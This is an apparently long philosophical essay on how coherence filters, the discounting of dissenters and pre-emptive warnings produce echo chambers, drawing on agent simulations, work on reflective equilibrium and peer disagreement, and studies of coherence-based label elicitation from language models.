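An agent with a filter can get stuck on its own. In *Coherentist Echo Chambers* (2025), Justin and Trpin asked what happens in a group. They start from C. Thi Nguyen's distinction between an epistemic bubble, whose members do not hear certain voices, and an echo chamber, whose members may hear them but distrust them. Nguyen thinks echo chambers usually form because someone discredits outsiders. Justin and Trpin asked whether a bubble could become an echo chamber without anyone discrediting them.

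They used the sprinkler world again, with groups of ten agents who shared their observations. Two, five or eight of the ten had the coherence filter. All ten began with the beliefs of a misleading source and at first received data only from that source. Its share of the data then fell by one percentage point per round, so all new data were accurate from round 100 until the simulation ended at round 300.

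The agents without the filter reliably formed accurate beliefs. Those with it, on average, hardly changed their beliefs after round 100, although they had 200 rounds of accurate data. Their average final distance from the truth ranged from 0.35 to 0.71, depending on the setting. They usually ended up closer to the truth when every agent could share data with every other. The number of agents with the filter made no consistent difference.

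Nobody in this model lies about outsiders or tells the others whom to distrust, but Justin and Trpin made the misleading source more coherent than the truth on all three of their measures. Agents who start with the more coherent picture and refuse to become less coherent are almost bound to reject the truth, just like the agent who put the chance of rain at 0.7. Justin and Trpin acknowledge this limitation and say they have not yet tested a less coherent source. They claim only to have found a possible explanation of echo chambers.

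Their assumption is still realistic in some cases. They point out that a conspiracy theory often gives a simpler and more coherent account of events than the one the evidence supports. The same can be true of moral doctrines. A doctrine that derives every duty from obedience to one leader is simpler and more coherent than most people's mixture of loyalties, and almost any outside consideration would make the views of someone who grew up with it less coherent.

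Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe (2026), in *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers*, studied coherence between agents' opinions and the beliefs behind them. An agent might favour a new tram line, for example, because it believes that trams reduce traffic. The agents listen only to neighbours whose opinions and beliefs are close enough to their own. When each agent also had to keep its opinions coherent with its beliefs, more echo chambers of belief formed, but with fewer members. The number of echo chambers of opinion did not rise, although a coding error had led an earlier version of the study to report that it did.

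### Inferring values by making them predict each other

Some researchers already use coherence to work out people's values. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts with a list of claims that nobody has marked as true or false, and a language model, which is a program trained to predict text. A search procedure then looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

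Score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is high if the model can guess each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts. On its own, it has a trivial solution, because labeling every claim "true" makes each label easy to predict from the rest. Wen and colleagues block this with simple rules, such as that A and B cannot each be better than the other. Without such rules, the search almost always ended in the trivial solution when the task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. So even here, the procedure needs something other than predictability to prevent it from becoming coherent by ignoring what the claims are about.

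Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to infer how people in 13 countries would answer survey questions. They then gave a language model the inferred answers as examples. On new questions, the model predicted each country's most common answer 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 per cent when the examples were real survey answers. When the examples were equally accurate but less coherent, the model's accuracy was about eight points lower. This is good evidence that coherence can be useful, but the method worked badly for some countries. For Nigeria, adding four human answers to questions on which the method was least certain raised accuracy by more than 30 points, to 70 per cent, even though coherence fell.

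Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that methods of this kind succeed when the language model is already a good approximation of whatever produced the right answers. Similarly, in the sprinkler world, the filter was most useful to agents who had started near the truth.

It can also be hard to tell from such a method's own results when it has gone wrong. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM's results on the chatbot replies. Label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent. They could see this only because they had the correct labels to compare with. Someone using the method because they had no such labels would not have known when to stop.

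### When there may be no truth to measure against

Trpin and Justin could tell when the filter did harm because they had built the world and knew its probabilities. With values, researchers usually have to compare the results with human opinion. Mahbub and colleagues treat a country's most common answer as the correct one, so a Nigerian's less common answer counts as an error.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgments. ICM raised one model's accuracy on everyday moral questions from 65 to 86 per cent. But the questions came from a benchmark whose makers had discarded ambiguous cases, for example by requiring at least four of five raters to agree. The score therefore measures how well ICM recovers judgments that people already shared. It is little evidence of how ICM handles the cases that divide people,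 where reflection is most needed.

A coherent set of labels may also follow a pattern that nobody asked for. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods related to ICM on political statements. When the task was to identify which statements were factually correct, most of the methods' labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, the methods were about as confident about political value claims as about solutions to maths problems, so their confidence does not indicate whether a question has a right answer.

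How far the simulation results apply to people depends partly on what values are. If there are objective moral facts, the results apply directly, and a filter is safest for people whose values are already nearly right and who encounter a lot of random error. People who knew they were in that position would have little need to reflect, but nobody can check whether they are.

If there are no such facts, the right values for a person may be those she would hold after considering everything relevant. There can still be noise, such as a judgment she makes when tired and would not repeat, and bias, such as a judgment her upbringing leads her to repeat every time. But she cannot use a filtered process to define her ideal values, because whatever the filter kept out would then count as irrelevant, and there would be no standard by which the filter could have led her to the wrong values.

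It is also unclear what the probability of a value judgment is, so Shogenji's measure does not apply to values in any obvious way. ICM instead measures how well a model can predict one answer from the others, which partly reflects how common a combination of views is. For example, a hunter might refuse to eat farmed meat because he thinks farms are cruel. His views fit together well, but someone who knew only that he hunts would probably guess that he eats farmed meat. A procedure that maximises predictability might change his view of farms to match a typical hunter's, without finding anything wrong with his original view. Wen and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which someone prefers any poem that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than random guessing at finding this preference.

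Whatever values turn out to be, rejecting new considerations because they do not fit makes the result of reflection depend on the order in which someone encounters them. Suppose a woman believes that we have duties only to those who can make agreements with us. She later encounters the idea that it is wrong to neglect a baby, and then the idea that it is wrong to torment a dog. She rejects both because they conflict with her principle. If she had encountered both ideas before the principle, she might have built her views around protecting those who can suffer and rejected the principle instead.

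## When it is right to discount a judgment or a dissenter

The woman rejected the ideas about the baby and the dog because of what they implied. People also leave out judgments because of how someone came to make them, and this is often sensible. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case about it. She can step aside before anyone presents evidence, so nobody needs to know how she would have ruled. The same rule would also remove a judge who had bet against the company.

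### Two filters

Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, list four conditions Rawls sets for considered judgments: the person is calm, has nothing to gain or lose by her answer, wants to get it right, and is confident in it or keeps to it over time. None of these conditions depends on what she concludes. They resemble the rules for judges, and Rawls himself pointed to judges, umpires and referees as people whose positions encourage this sort of impartiality.

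In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed a filter for desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when they can affect what he wants, while nobody praises, blames or pressures him. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process. For example, a man might avoid all dogs because one bit him as a child. He knows that most dogs are harmless, but his aversion fades only after he has pictured this many times. The filter works here because he had generalised from one untypical dog.

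But vivid reflection can also remove a desire that isn't based on a mistake. Suppose a woman wants to give a kidney to a stranger. She already knows what the operation involves, but after watching a film of it every evening for a month, she can no longer bear the idea. Brandt could fairly reply that she should picture the stranger's recovery just as vividly, but the result may still depend on how squeamish she is. Losing the desire this way counts against it only if she can say what was wrong with it.

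Rawls's filter can also remove too much. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pointed out in 2010 that a person of colour has a strong interest in the judgment that nobody should count for less because of their colour. Read strictly, the condition that she must not stand to gain from a judgment would stop her from using it. Edward suggests that she start from similar judgments in which she has less at stake, such as the judgment that a university should not dismiss a man for having a tattoo. She can then reach a principle that also protects her. Rechnitzer and Schmidt take the condition to require only that she would still agree if the matter did not affect her.

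Rechnitzer and Schmidt would drop the filter and let in judgments affected by anger, self-interest or hesitation, but trust them less during reflection. Anger can draw attention to an injustice that people have no words for yet. When most people thought homosexuality was a sin, someone who judged otherwise may well have done so hesitantly. Rechnitzer and Schmidt allow that a filter might save time when time is short. Otherwise their proposal seems better, since a judgment that rests only on self-interest can still be rejected later, and excluding a judgment at the start leaves no chance of finding out that it was right.

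### Why the starting judgments carry so much weight

Kelly and McGrath also thought that Rawls's filter let in too much. They imagined someone who judges that we are morally required to kill at random occasionally. He might meet all four conditions, and might then adjust his other views to fit that judgment. By contrast, a biologist who starts with baseless beliefs about fruit flies will lose them if she applies the best scientific methods correctly. Kelly and McGrath concluded that reflection should start only from judgments that already have some credibility of their own. Most of the work would then be identifying those judgments, before anyone looks for an equilibrium.

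Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that the random killer would have to do much more than make his views consistent with each other. To reach wide reflective equilibrium, he must face every relevant argument against killing at random, and many of these rest on things that people firmly believe, such as human rights or some version of the Golden Rule. It is hard to think of even one argument for killing at random whose premises anyone finds credible. They admit that they cannot prove he would change his mind, and they say that if he did not, the judgment would be reasonable for him to hold.

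Their reply works for someone who shares most of our other moral beliefs. As they acknowledge, it relies on an assumption about which beliefs people actually have. It therefore supports part of Kelly and McGrath's point. The random killer would change his view because of his other starting judgments, and a person without those judgments might never change.

A stricter filter creates a problem because someone has to decide which judgments are credible. Errors of fact are the easiest case, since people who disagree about morality can often agree about the facts. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* excludes any judgment that rests on such an error. But if the person choosing the inputs counts a judgment as credible because it matches her own moral views, the process will simply return those views. Baumberger and Brun instead require that enough of the commitments a person ends up with have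 some credibility apart from their coherence, so a doubtful judgment can still be included at the start and tested.

### Agreement by definition

A winery might announce that every competent taster prefers its wine, but count as competent only the tasters who prefer it. Nobody could refute the claim or learn anything about the wine from it. Likewise, if the definition of "fully rational" includes not approving of cruelty, then all fully rational people agree that cruelty is wrong, however many people disagree.

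Smith tried to avoid this in 1994. As Sobel explains, Smith's fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. She uses her imagination, makes no mistakes about means and ends, is not depressed or apathetic, and wants her desires to be coherent and justified. These conditions do not specify any conclusion, so they leave open whether everyone who met them would want the same things. Smith claimed that there are reasons for action only if they would, and that we can have some confidence that they would.

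Smith does not expect fully rational people to share tastes, because he treats a taste as part of a person's circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, a good wine bar nearby would give him a reason to go there. Sobel accepts this, but uses a distinction of Allan Gibbard's to show how much disagreement remains. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He opposes cruelty even for a situation in which he would want to be cruel, so his opposition is an ideal rather than a taste.

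On Smith's view, fully rational people would have to agree about which of their preferences are ideals and share all of those ideals, including ones that have little to do with morality. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they were to stop caring how they look, while others think of fashion as a matter of taste. Sobel doubts that Smith has justified the claim that such differences would disappear. He also points out the odd consequence that someone who followed Smith's procedure perfectly would have no reason to do anything if they then found that other people had followed it and reached different desires.

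The blog post *Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) presents one of Smith's better defences. Smith suggests that a belief is true a priori, meaning knowable without observation, if everyone would reach it by bringing their initial beliefs into reflective equilibrium. If so, we have as much reason to expect agreement about what is valuable as about what is true a priori. This is a problem for anyone who confidently expects agreement about one and rules it out about the other. But the comparison could equally lead someone to doubt both. Smith also now calls his 1994 approach a dead end.

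Suppose people who met all the conditions still disagreed. Smith could conclude that there are no reasons for action, or that reasons do not require agreement. *Converging on values* (1999), which is pessimistic about agreement, argues that if there are reasons, we should doubt either Smith's account of them or his view that they are the same for everyone. Smith could keep his whole theory only by saying that the dissenters were not fully rational, so anyone who holds such a theory has a motive to find fault with dissenters.

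Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asked why these theories look to ideal people. If we want to know the time, it makes sense to check that a watch has a good battery, because the watch is meant to track something independent of it. We would have no such reason to check if the time were whatever the watch showed. In a passage quoted in the online post *Against utilitarianism*, Enoch notes that most people who appeal to ideal responses think those responses make things valuable. They therefore cannot say that they idealise to track values more accurately.

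One reason to appeal to ideal conditions is that people's actual responses often give the wrong results. But anyone who chooses those conditions to get the right results, as the winery chooses its tasters, must already know which results are right.

Sobel's better answer is that people who base value on desire have their own reason to prefer informed desires. Telling Yudkowsky's Fred which box holds the diamond helps him get what he already cares about, and nobody has to decide beforehand what he ought to want. Another reply compares values with colours. Even if things are red because of how they look to us, it still makes sense to look at them in good light. Enoch disputes Sobel's answer in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Even if Sobel's answer succeeds, it supports giving people information, but not removing a desire because it does not fit the rest, or excluding a person because she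 does not fit in with everyone else.

### Explaining a disagreement away

People who do not make agreement true by definition may still say that anyone who disagrees is ignorant, biased or self-interested. Sometimes this is true, but they have to show that the ignorance, bias or self-interest influenced the dissenter and would have led him to his view whether or not the view was correct.

A landlord who opposes rent control has a financial motive, but he might have reached the same opinion without it. If people who knew as much as he did but owned no property usually disagreed with him, that would be better evidence that the motive shaped his opinion. The tenants who disagree with him have a financial motive too, so if a motive is enough to discount his view, it is also enough to discount theirs, and only the arguments about rent control are left.

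The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Peter Singer's more sophisticated explanation of why, in the trolley cases, many people would divert the trolley but most would not push the man. Singer thinks evolution left us with a strong emotional reaction to killing at close quarters. People could push each other to their deaths a million years ago, but trolleys have existed for less than two centuries. He thinks this difference has no moral importance and concludes that such judgments should not play a central role in moral theory.

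Singer's argument is much better than calling his opponents biased, because he names a specific cause and gives a reason to think it irrelevant. But the judgment that five deaths are worse than one also has a history, perhaps in a concern for others that helped human groups survive. If having evolved is enough to discredit the judgment he rejects, it may discredit this one too. Singer needs to show that one history distorts our judgment in a way the other does not.

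We can't settle who is biased by looking at expertise either. In a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, cited in the encyclopedia, the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

T. M. Scanlon suggests that when we disagree with someone, we look for the points where our reasoning diverged. We may have started with different judgments, adjusted them differently later, or considered different principles. At each point, we should ask whether we made the better decision or should now revise our own view. Sometimes neither person will have made a mistake. *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* (Lohse, 2024) describes Rawls's later view that people who reason freely will arrive at incompatible but equally reasonable moral doctrines. If Rawls was right, disagreement alone is not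 evidence that anyone has reasoned badly.

### Judging a dissenter on other grounds

David Christensen proposed that when we decide how far to trust someone who disagrees with us, we should set aside our own reasoning about the disputed question. Philosophers call this rule independence. If two people get different answers to 5,243,324 × 922, each can consider the other's training and past accuracy without assuming that her own answer is right.

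A 2007 argument by Adam Elga supports this rule. Two friends judge a long series of races between two horses, and nobody tells them which horse won. They regard each other as equally good judges. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is 70 per cent confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements she will expect to have been right about seventy times and will conclude that she is the better judge, even though she has only compared her friend's answers with her own.

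Elga thought this absurd even if she really is the better judge. Kelly had argued that whoever has in fact assessed the evidence correctly may stand by their conclusion. Kelly may be right about what the evidence supports, but the argument does not help two people who each believe they are the one who got it right.

The rule still allows people to discount a dissenter. If someone knows that her friend cannot think clearly in hot weather, she can trust him less about a race on a hot day. She can also consider how strange an answer is. Suppose two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The first may be confident that the second has made a mistake, because even before doing the sum she would have expected such a strange answer to be wrong. But if her friend finds $28 just as absurd, and each of them has been wrong about half the time in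 past disputes like this, Elga says she should think that either of them could be right.

### When people disagree about nearly everything

Elga's view seems to imply that we should give up most of our moral and political convictions, since people as thoughtful and well informed as we are reject them. He answers with the example of Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, even when she sets aside her own reasoning about it. She therefore does not regard Beth as a peer on abortion, meaning someone as likely as she is to be right about it, and need not give Beth's view equal weight.

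Elga adds that if Beth has been wrong often enough, her disagreement should make Ann more confident. To see what this involves, suppose Ann expects to be right about such questions 80 per cent of the time. She and Beth have discussed 20 linked yes-or-no questions and disagreed about 14. Ann marks Beth's answers against her own, so she thinks Beth is right only 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, then on learning that Beth disagrees about abortion, Ann's probability of being right becomes:

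(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.90

Beth can mark Ann's answers in the same way and reach 90 per cent confidence in the opposite view. At least one of them is wrong, and each has become more confident after learning only that the other disagrees.

One objection is that Ann has no right to assume she is correct about the linked questions, and should treat the whole cluster as one large dispute and set it aside. Elga replies that if she sets aside that much, there is no longer any fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether mathematical ability makes someone a better judge of ethics is itself partly an ethical question.

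This reply is also the main objection to the independence rule. The more people disagree about, the more the rule tells them to set aside, and in the deepest disputes there may be too little left to judge anyone by. Elga and Christensen agree that we should set aside our reasoning about the disputed question, but the effect depends on how much that question includes. If it is only abortion, Ann can discount Beth's view because of Beth's other opinions, but if it is the whole cluster of related questions, Ann may have no basis for trusting or distrusting her.

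Elga takes this to mean that his view does not require Ann to change her mind, which seems right. But a reflection procedure that combines several people's values also has to decide whose judgments to use, and having no basis for trusting or distrusting Beth is not a reason to leave her out. A procedure that let Ann exclude Beth because of Ann's own opinions would also let Beth exclude Ann. Elga insists that people should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that even on his view most of us should defer to others more than we do.

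He extends the argument to a person's past and future selves. After a religious conversion, for example, someone may think her former self was wrong about so much that she should heavily discount its beliefs. This matters for value extrapolation because today's Fred and an extrapolated Fred who has changed his mind about most things would have equally good reason to discount each other.

Discounting others also harms the person who does it. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* gives the example of two palaeontologists, Jack and Jill, who disagree about evidence they both understand. If Jack can easily dismiss Jill's opinion, he has no reason to re-examine his own or look for more evidence. Members of an echo chamber dismiss outsiders just as easily.

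### A test, and a defender of cruelty

We can leave out a judgment for an independent fault if someone could have found the fault without knowing the conclusion, and if we would also leave out judgments on our own side that had it. If our only evidence of the fault is the conclusion, we are leaving the judgment out because we disagree with it. The judge with shares has an independent fault. The wine tasters were excluded for their conclusions. Excluding the landlord is proper only if we also exclude the tenants. A fault that passes this test may still be more common on one side, so we also need to check the filter for bias.

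Norman Daniels similarly required that the theories supporting a person's moral principles not rest on the same judgments as the principles. Otherwise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the theories add no support. Likewise, a theory that some people have a defective moral sense cannot justify excluding them if the only evidence of the defect is that they hold the disputed moral view.

A hard case is Otto, who thinks it is right to torment animals in public because crowds enjoy it. He knows how much the animals suffer, is calm, makes no money from the shows, and has held this view for twenty years, so he passes Rawls's filter. He also passes Brandt's, because he has pictured the animals' suffering as vividly as anyone could and still wants the shows to go on.

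If Otto is bad at recognising distress, that is an independent fault, since a psychologist could test for it with recordings of faces and voices, without asking what he thinks about animals. But it would not explain the disagreement, because Otto agrees that the animals suffer terribly but denies that this makes the shows wrong.

Perhaps, then, Otto feels no sympathy. A psychologist might be able to test that as well, but a lack of sympathy makes him a poor judge of cruelty only if sympathy is a good guide to what is wrong, which he would deny. He would still have a reason to distrust his own judgment if people without sympathy often made mistakes about promises or fairness, by standards he accepts. Without such evidence, calling him defective would only be another way of saying that he is wrong.

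We trust our reaction to the $280 share of a modest bill partly because people can add up the bill again and find the mistake. We have no similar way to check moral answers that seem absurd to us, so we shouldn't dismiss Otto's view in the same way. He may find our concern for the animals just as absurd.

If nobody can find an independent fault, others should keep Otto's judgment and try to answer it. Otto would object if someone hurt him to amuse a crowd. If he objects because it would hurt, he has to explain why the animals' pain is different. He might say that animals cannot reason, but neither can babies, and he may not be willing to torment babies. Many people would then change their minds, and their agreement would come from answering a judgment rather than removing it.

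But Otto might accept every implication, and his critics could still reject his view and stop the shows. Daniels thought we could stop judging it wrong to inflict gratuitous pain on another person only if a great many of our other beliefs changed too. For most people, the same is probably true of inflicting such pain on animals. That gives them good reason to keep opposing cruelty, though it gives Otto none. Like Gibbard, they can oppose it without claiming that every ideal reasoner would agree. But they cannot honestly leave Otto out and then report that reflection produced unanimous agreement.

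## How a group can make outside criticism count for nothing

People who can find no fault in Otto apart from his disagreement with them have to answer his objections. A group can keep its members from having to do this by teaching them, before they meet any critics, that all critics are dishonest or deluded. The members may then hear every objection to their doctrine without taking any of them seriously.

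### Missing voices and distrusted voices

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen explains why such an echo chamber is harder to escape than an epistemic bubble, where other voices are merely missing. He imagines getting his news only from professors of aesthetics, all of them intelligent and reliable. He would keep up with opera and ballet but might not learn that his country was sliding into fascism. But he would have no reason to distrust anyone else, so reading a good newspaper could get him out of the bubble.

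The beliefs people must share to belong to an echo chamber include reasons to distrust outsiders. Nguyen's toy example is a cult whose leader teaches that ghosts from Mars control the mind of everyone outside the group. The leader says the ghosts hate the group for knowing about them, so they will call it a cult. When a follower's sister calls it a cult, the follower has a reason to ignore her and more reason to trust the leader, who predicted what she would say.

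Some researchers have concluded that worries about echo chambers are exaggerated, because people on the left and right visit many of the same news sites. Nguyen replies that this is evidence only against bubbles. He cites Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of Rush Limbaugh's audience. Limbaugh, an American radio host, constantly attacked the mainstream media, and his listeners' beliefs could survive frequent contact with opposing views.

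That is evidence that exposure can fail to change people's minds. Nguyen also thinks exposure can strengthen their beliefs, but he supports this more with the reasoning in the Mars example than with data.

### A warning in advance

Evidential pre-emption occurs when a speaker makes a claim and also warns that others will deny it (Begby, 2021, *Evidential Preemption*). In 2015, for example, the television host Bill O'Reilly told viewers that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were machines replacing workers and the high cost of doing business.

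Begby argues that if viewers are justified in believing O'Reilly about wages, they are also justified in assuming he has weighed the evidence properly. In that case, they should also accept his view that Obama's explanation is wrong. When they later hear that explanation from Obama, they have already taken it into account.

An illustration with invented figures shows how strong the effect can be. Nora is 80 per cent sure of her group's doctrine. She thinks an outsider who examines it will criticise it with probability 0.2 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. If an outsider does criticise it, her confidence falls to

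(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.50

Now suppose the group's leader had warned her that outsiders resent the truth and will attack it. She now thinks that if the doctrine is true, an outsider will criticise it with probability 0.95. After the same criticism, her confidence is

(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.83

Criticism now makes her more confident in the doctrine, because she thinks criticism is slightly more likely if the doctrine is true than if it is false. If she thought criticism was equally likely either way, it would not change her confidence.

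The warning also has a cost for the group, which appears if the outsider examines the doctrine and does not criticise it.

| Nora's confidence, starting from 80% | Outsider criticises | Outsider does not criticise |
|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 50% | 94% |
| With the warning | 83% | 50% |

If Nora's doctrine leads her to expect hostility, a friendly response should make her less confident in it. She cannot consistently count both responses as support, because a doctrine that makes one more likely must make the other less likely.

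Nguyen describes an online forum whose members believed that a pizza restaurant in the United States was the centre of a child trafficking ring. One of them, Edgar Welch, went there with a rifle, found no captive children, and surrendered to the police. The other members decided that he was a paid actor. If he had found a child, they would surely have treated it as proof, so they should have treated his failure to find one as evidence against the theory.

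The calculation also considers only whether criticism occurs and leaves out what the critic says. If the critic gives an argument that Nora can check for herself, the warning is no reason to skip checking it. But as Nguyen points out, people can check very little alone. Even a climatologist depends on statisticians, chemists and programmers, so someone who distrusts all of them can dismiss most of the evidence about the climate.

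### Should the warning itself cause doubt?

Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, objects that Begby overlooks the evidence in the warning itself. Suppose a stranger tells you it is 2 pm and adds that other people may say it is 4 pm. You should trust her less than if she had told you only the time, because you now know that people disagree. If you then meet someone who says it is 4 pm, your confidence may not change much, but only because it should have fallen already.

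There is a similar problem hidden in Nora's figures. She accepted the leader's story about outsiders without question and stayed 80 per cent sure of the doctrine. Suppose instead she thinks that, if the doctrine is true, there is only a 50 per cent chance that outsiders resent it. The probability of criticism if the doctrine is true is then halfway between 0.2 and 0.95, or 0.575, and criticism lowers her confidence in the doctrine to about 74 per cent. Criticism would raise her confidence only if she were more than 80 per cent sure that the story about outsiders holds if the doctrine is true, so she needs a good reason to believe that story too.

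Butzer concludes that pre-emption works only when the hearer already has good reason to trust the speaker more than the critics. If a professor of constitutional law warns you that others will defend a court's decision, you can discount a stranger in a bar who defends it. But you could have discounted the stranger without the warning, and the warning gives you no reason to discount an equally eminent professor.

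Butzer quotes this reply from Begby. Suppose you have good reason to trust Smith and know nothing about Jones. If Smith warns you that Jones is unreliable, you learn something about Jones. Butzer answers that you also learn of Jones's disagreement with Smith, and Jones may be sincere and well informed. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on what Smith says. If Smith says that Jones works for the manufacturer, you can check this without settling the dispute, as the independence rule requires. If Smith says only that Jones will disagree, you have learned nothing against Jones.

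This does little to help someone who grew up trusting the leader more than anyone else. Butzer accepts that O'Reilly's admirers are consistent when they discount his opponents, given how much they trust him, but that leaves open whether they should trust him that much.

### Are the members irrational?

Nguyen imagines a teenager who grew up in an echo chamber. Children reasonably trust their parents, so the teenager is not to blame for believing what they taught. The teenager is curious, looks for new sources and investigates whether they are reliable. But the teenager can only judge them by beliefs that came from the echo chamber, so each investigation ends in more distrust of outsiders.

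*What's so bad about echo chambers?* (Ranalli and Malcolm, 2023) describes the real case of Guinevere Turner, who grew up in an isolated American commune. Its leader said that a UFO would take the members to Venus on 5 January 1974, and she and the others sat up all night listening for its hum. Everyone she trusted believed the prediction, and she had no access to anyone who would have questioned it, so Ranalli and Malcolm find it hard to call her irrational.

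Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues that even adults who choose their company, and so might seem more open to blame, can come to dismiss outside criticism by reasonable steps. Nobody can investigate everything alone, so everyone has to decide whose judgment to rely on. If you believe something on good evidence, you should expect people who agree with you to be better judges of it than people who don't. Their agreement then makes you more confident, and you come to regard people who disagree with you on many questions as reliably wrong, much as Ann came to regard Beth.

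Nguyen gives an example of this going too far. Suppose you think the Paleo diet is the best diet, and you choose advisers because they think so too. Even if each of them reached that view independently, you guaranteed their agreement by choosing them for it, so it should not make you more confident about the diet. You may still have some reason to consult them about a new question.

Hales (2025), in *How to Build an Epistemic Echo Chamber*, makes a bolder claim, that echo chambers are the predictable result of rational belief formation. His model has three steps:

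- Amplification: the group is more confident than its average member.
- Reflection: members see how confident the group is and become more confident themselves.
- Recursion: their increased confidence feeds back into the group's, and the process repeats.

Hales models amplification with the mathematics of majority voting. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, heads wins the best of three tosses 64.8 per cent of the time and the best of five about 68.3 per cent. Similarly, if each of 100 people is 55.2 per cent sure of something, Hales says the group is 80 per cent sure. When the members see this, they might each move up to 56.5 per cent, which takes the group to 90 per cent. If this keeps repeating, everyone approaches certainty.

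But the 80 per cent is the chance that most members would vote for the doctrine if each voted for it 55.2 per cent of the time. It would be the chance that the majority is right only if each member were right 55.2 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent. Hales says he does not need these conditions because he is explaining why the members agree, not whether they are right. But the members need something like them, since the group's confidence gives them a reason to become more confident only if it is a sign that the doctrine is true.

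Suppose all 100 members began undecided, and each reached 55.2 per cent after seeing one piece of evidence. If the pieces are independent, a member who learns how all the others responded should immediately become almost certain, with odds of about a billion to one. If they all read the same pamphlet, learning how the others responded should not change her confidence. Either way, she learns nothing new next week, when the others report that they have become more confident because of each other.

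Hales anticipates the objection that members are reusing old evidence. He compares them to people in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for himself and both end up worse off. But each prisoner gains by defecting, whatever the other does, whereas counting the same evidence twice does not make anyone's beliefs more accurate.

He also appeals to a theorem by Robert Aumann. If two rational people start with the same probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. The theorem requires people to agree, but not to become more confident each time they talk, and Hales's 100 members already agree at 55.2 per cent.

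Hales therefore gives a plausible account of how sincere people might talk each other into certainty, but he doesn't show that doing so is rational. He also explains why they stop listening to outsiders. Someone who is 51 per cent sure of a politician will consider evidence of corruption, while someone who is 99.99 per cent sure will see no point. On this account, an echo chamber can produce distrust of outsiders even if distrust didn't create it.

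### If everyone lives in an echo chamber

Hales thinks some echo chambers are good. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey sees no benefit in consulting climate change deniers when she already has reliable sources, since she could only pick up false beliefs from them. Hales agrees, but admits that members of good and bad echo chambers use the same reasoning to dismiss outsiders, and that they all think their own echo chamber is good.

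Ranalli and Malcolm reply that even an echo chamber full of true beliefs harms its members. Someone who hears only from people who accept climate change may be right about it and still be unable to explain what is wrong with a denier's argument. This is a loss, especially for someone who reflects to test their views against objections.

Carey and Ventham, in *There is no fresh air*, argue that the idea of an echo chamber is too broad to identify a defect. On the usual definitions, an echo chamber is a group whose members share a core belief, reinforce it, and discredit people who reject it. A university chemistry department fits this description. So do the customers of a corner shop, who all believe that money can buy goods. If a man tells them that money isn't real, they will laugh at him, and their laughter will reinforce their belief.

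Carey and Ventham add that we need such groups. Chemists could not get anything done if they had to defend the foundations of chemistry before every experiment. A 1944 American manual for saboteurs recommends paralysing an organisation by reopening decisions made at the last meeting.

The customers arguably differ from members of an echo chamber, but not completely. They are laughing at what the man said, and would probably still believe him if he told them it was raining, whereas on Nguyen's account an echo chamber discredits people merely for being outsiders. But Nguyen himself says that if someone supports conversion therapy, he will distrust them on any social or moral topic. He also notes that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most people.

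Carey and Ventham are therefore right that calling a group an echo chamber does not show that its members are mistaken. They recommend narrower questions, such as when it is appropriate to distrust someone. When judging how well a group has reflected, one useful question is whether a critic could do anything to regain its members' trust. A chemist with a strange result can invite others to repeat the experiment, but a follower's sister can do nothing, because the members believe that whatever she says comes from the ghosts.

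### Starting again

Nguyen's proposed way out starts from Thomas Kelly's principle that the order in which people receive evidence should not affect what it is reasonable for them to believe. The teenager violates this principle, because someone who had met a wide range of sources before the echo chamber would probably have found its doctrine suspicious.

Nguyen suggests a "social epistemic reboot" to undo the effect of this order. The teenager suspends all their beliefs, including beliefs about whom to trust, and starts learning again. Descartes also proposed discarding his beliefs and starting again, but he would accept only what was certain. Nguyen's teenager may trust other people, as long as everyone gets the same trust at first.

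His example is Derek Black, the child of a neo-Nazi and a teenage star of white nationalist radio. At college, nearly everyone shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, began inviting Black to Shabbat dinners and was consistently kind. Black slowly came to trust Stevenson, left the movement, and spent years building a new view of the world from sources such as Arabic literature, rap and the mainstream media.

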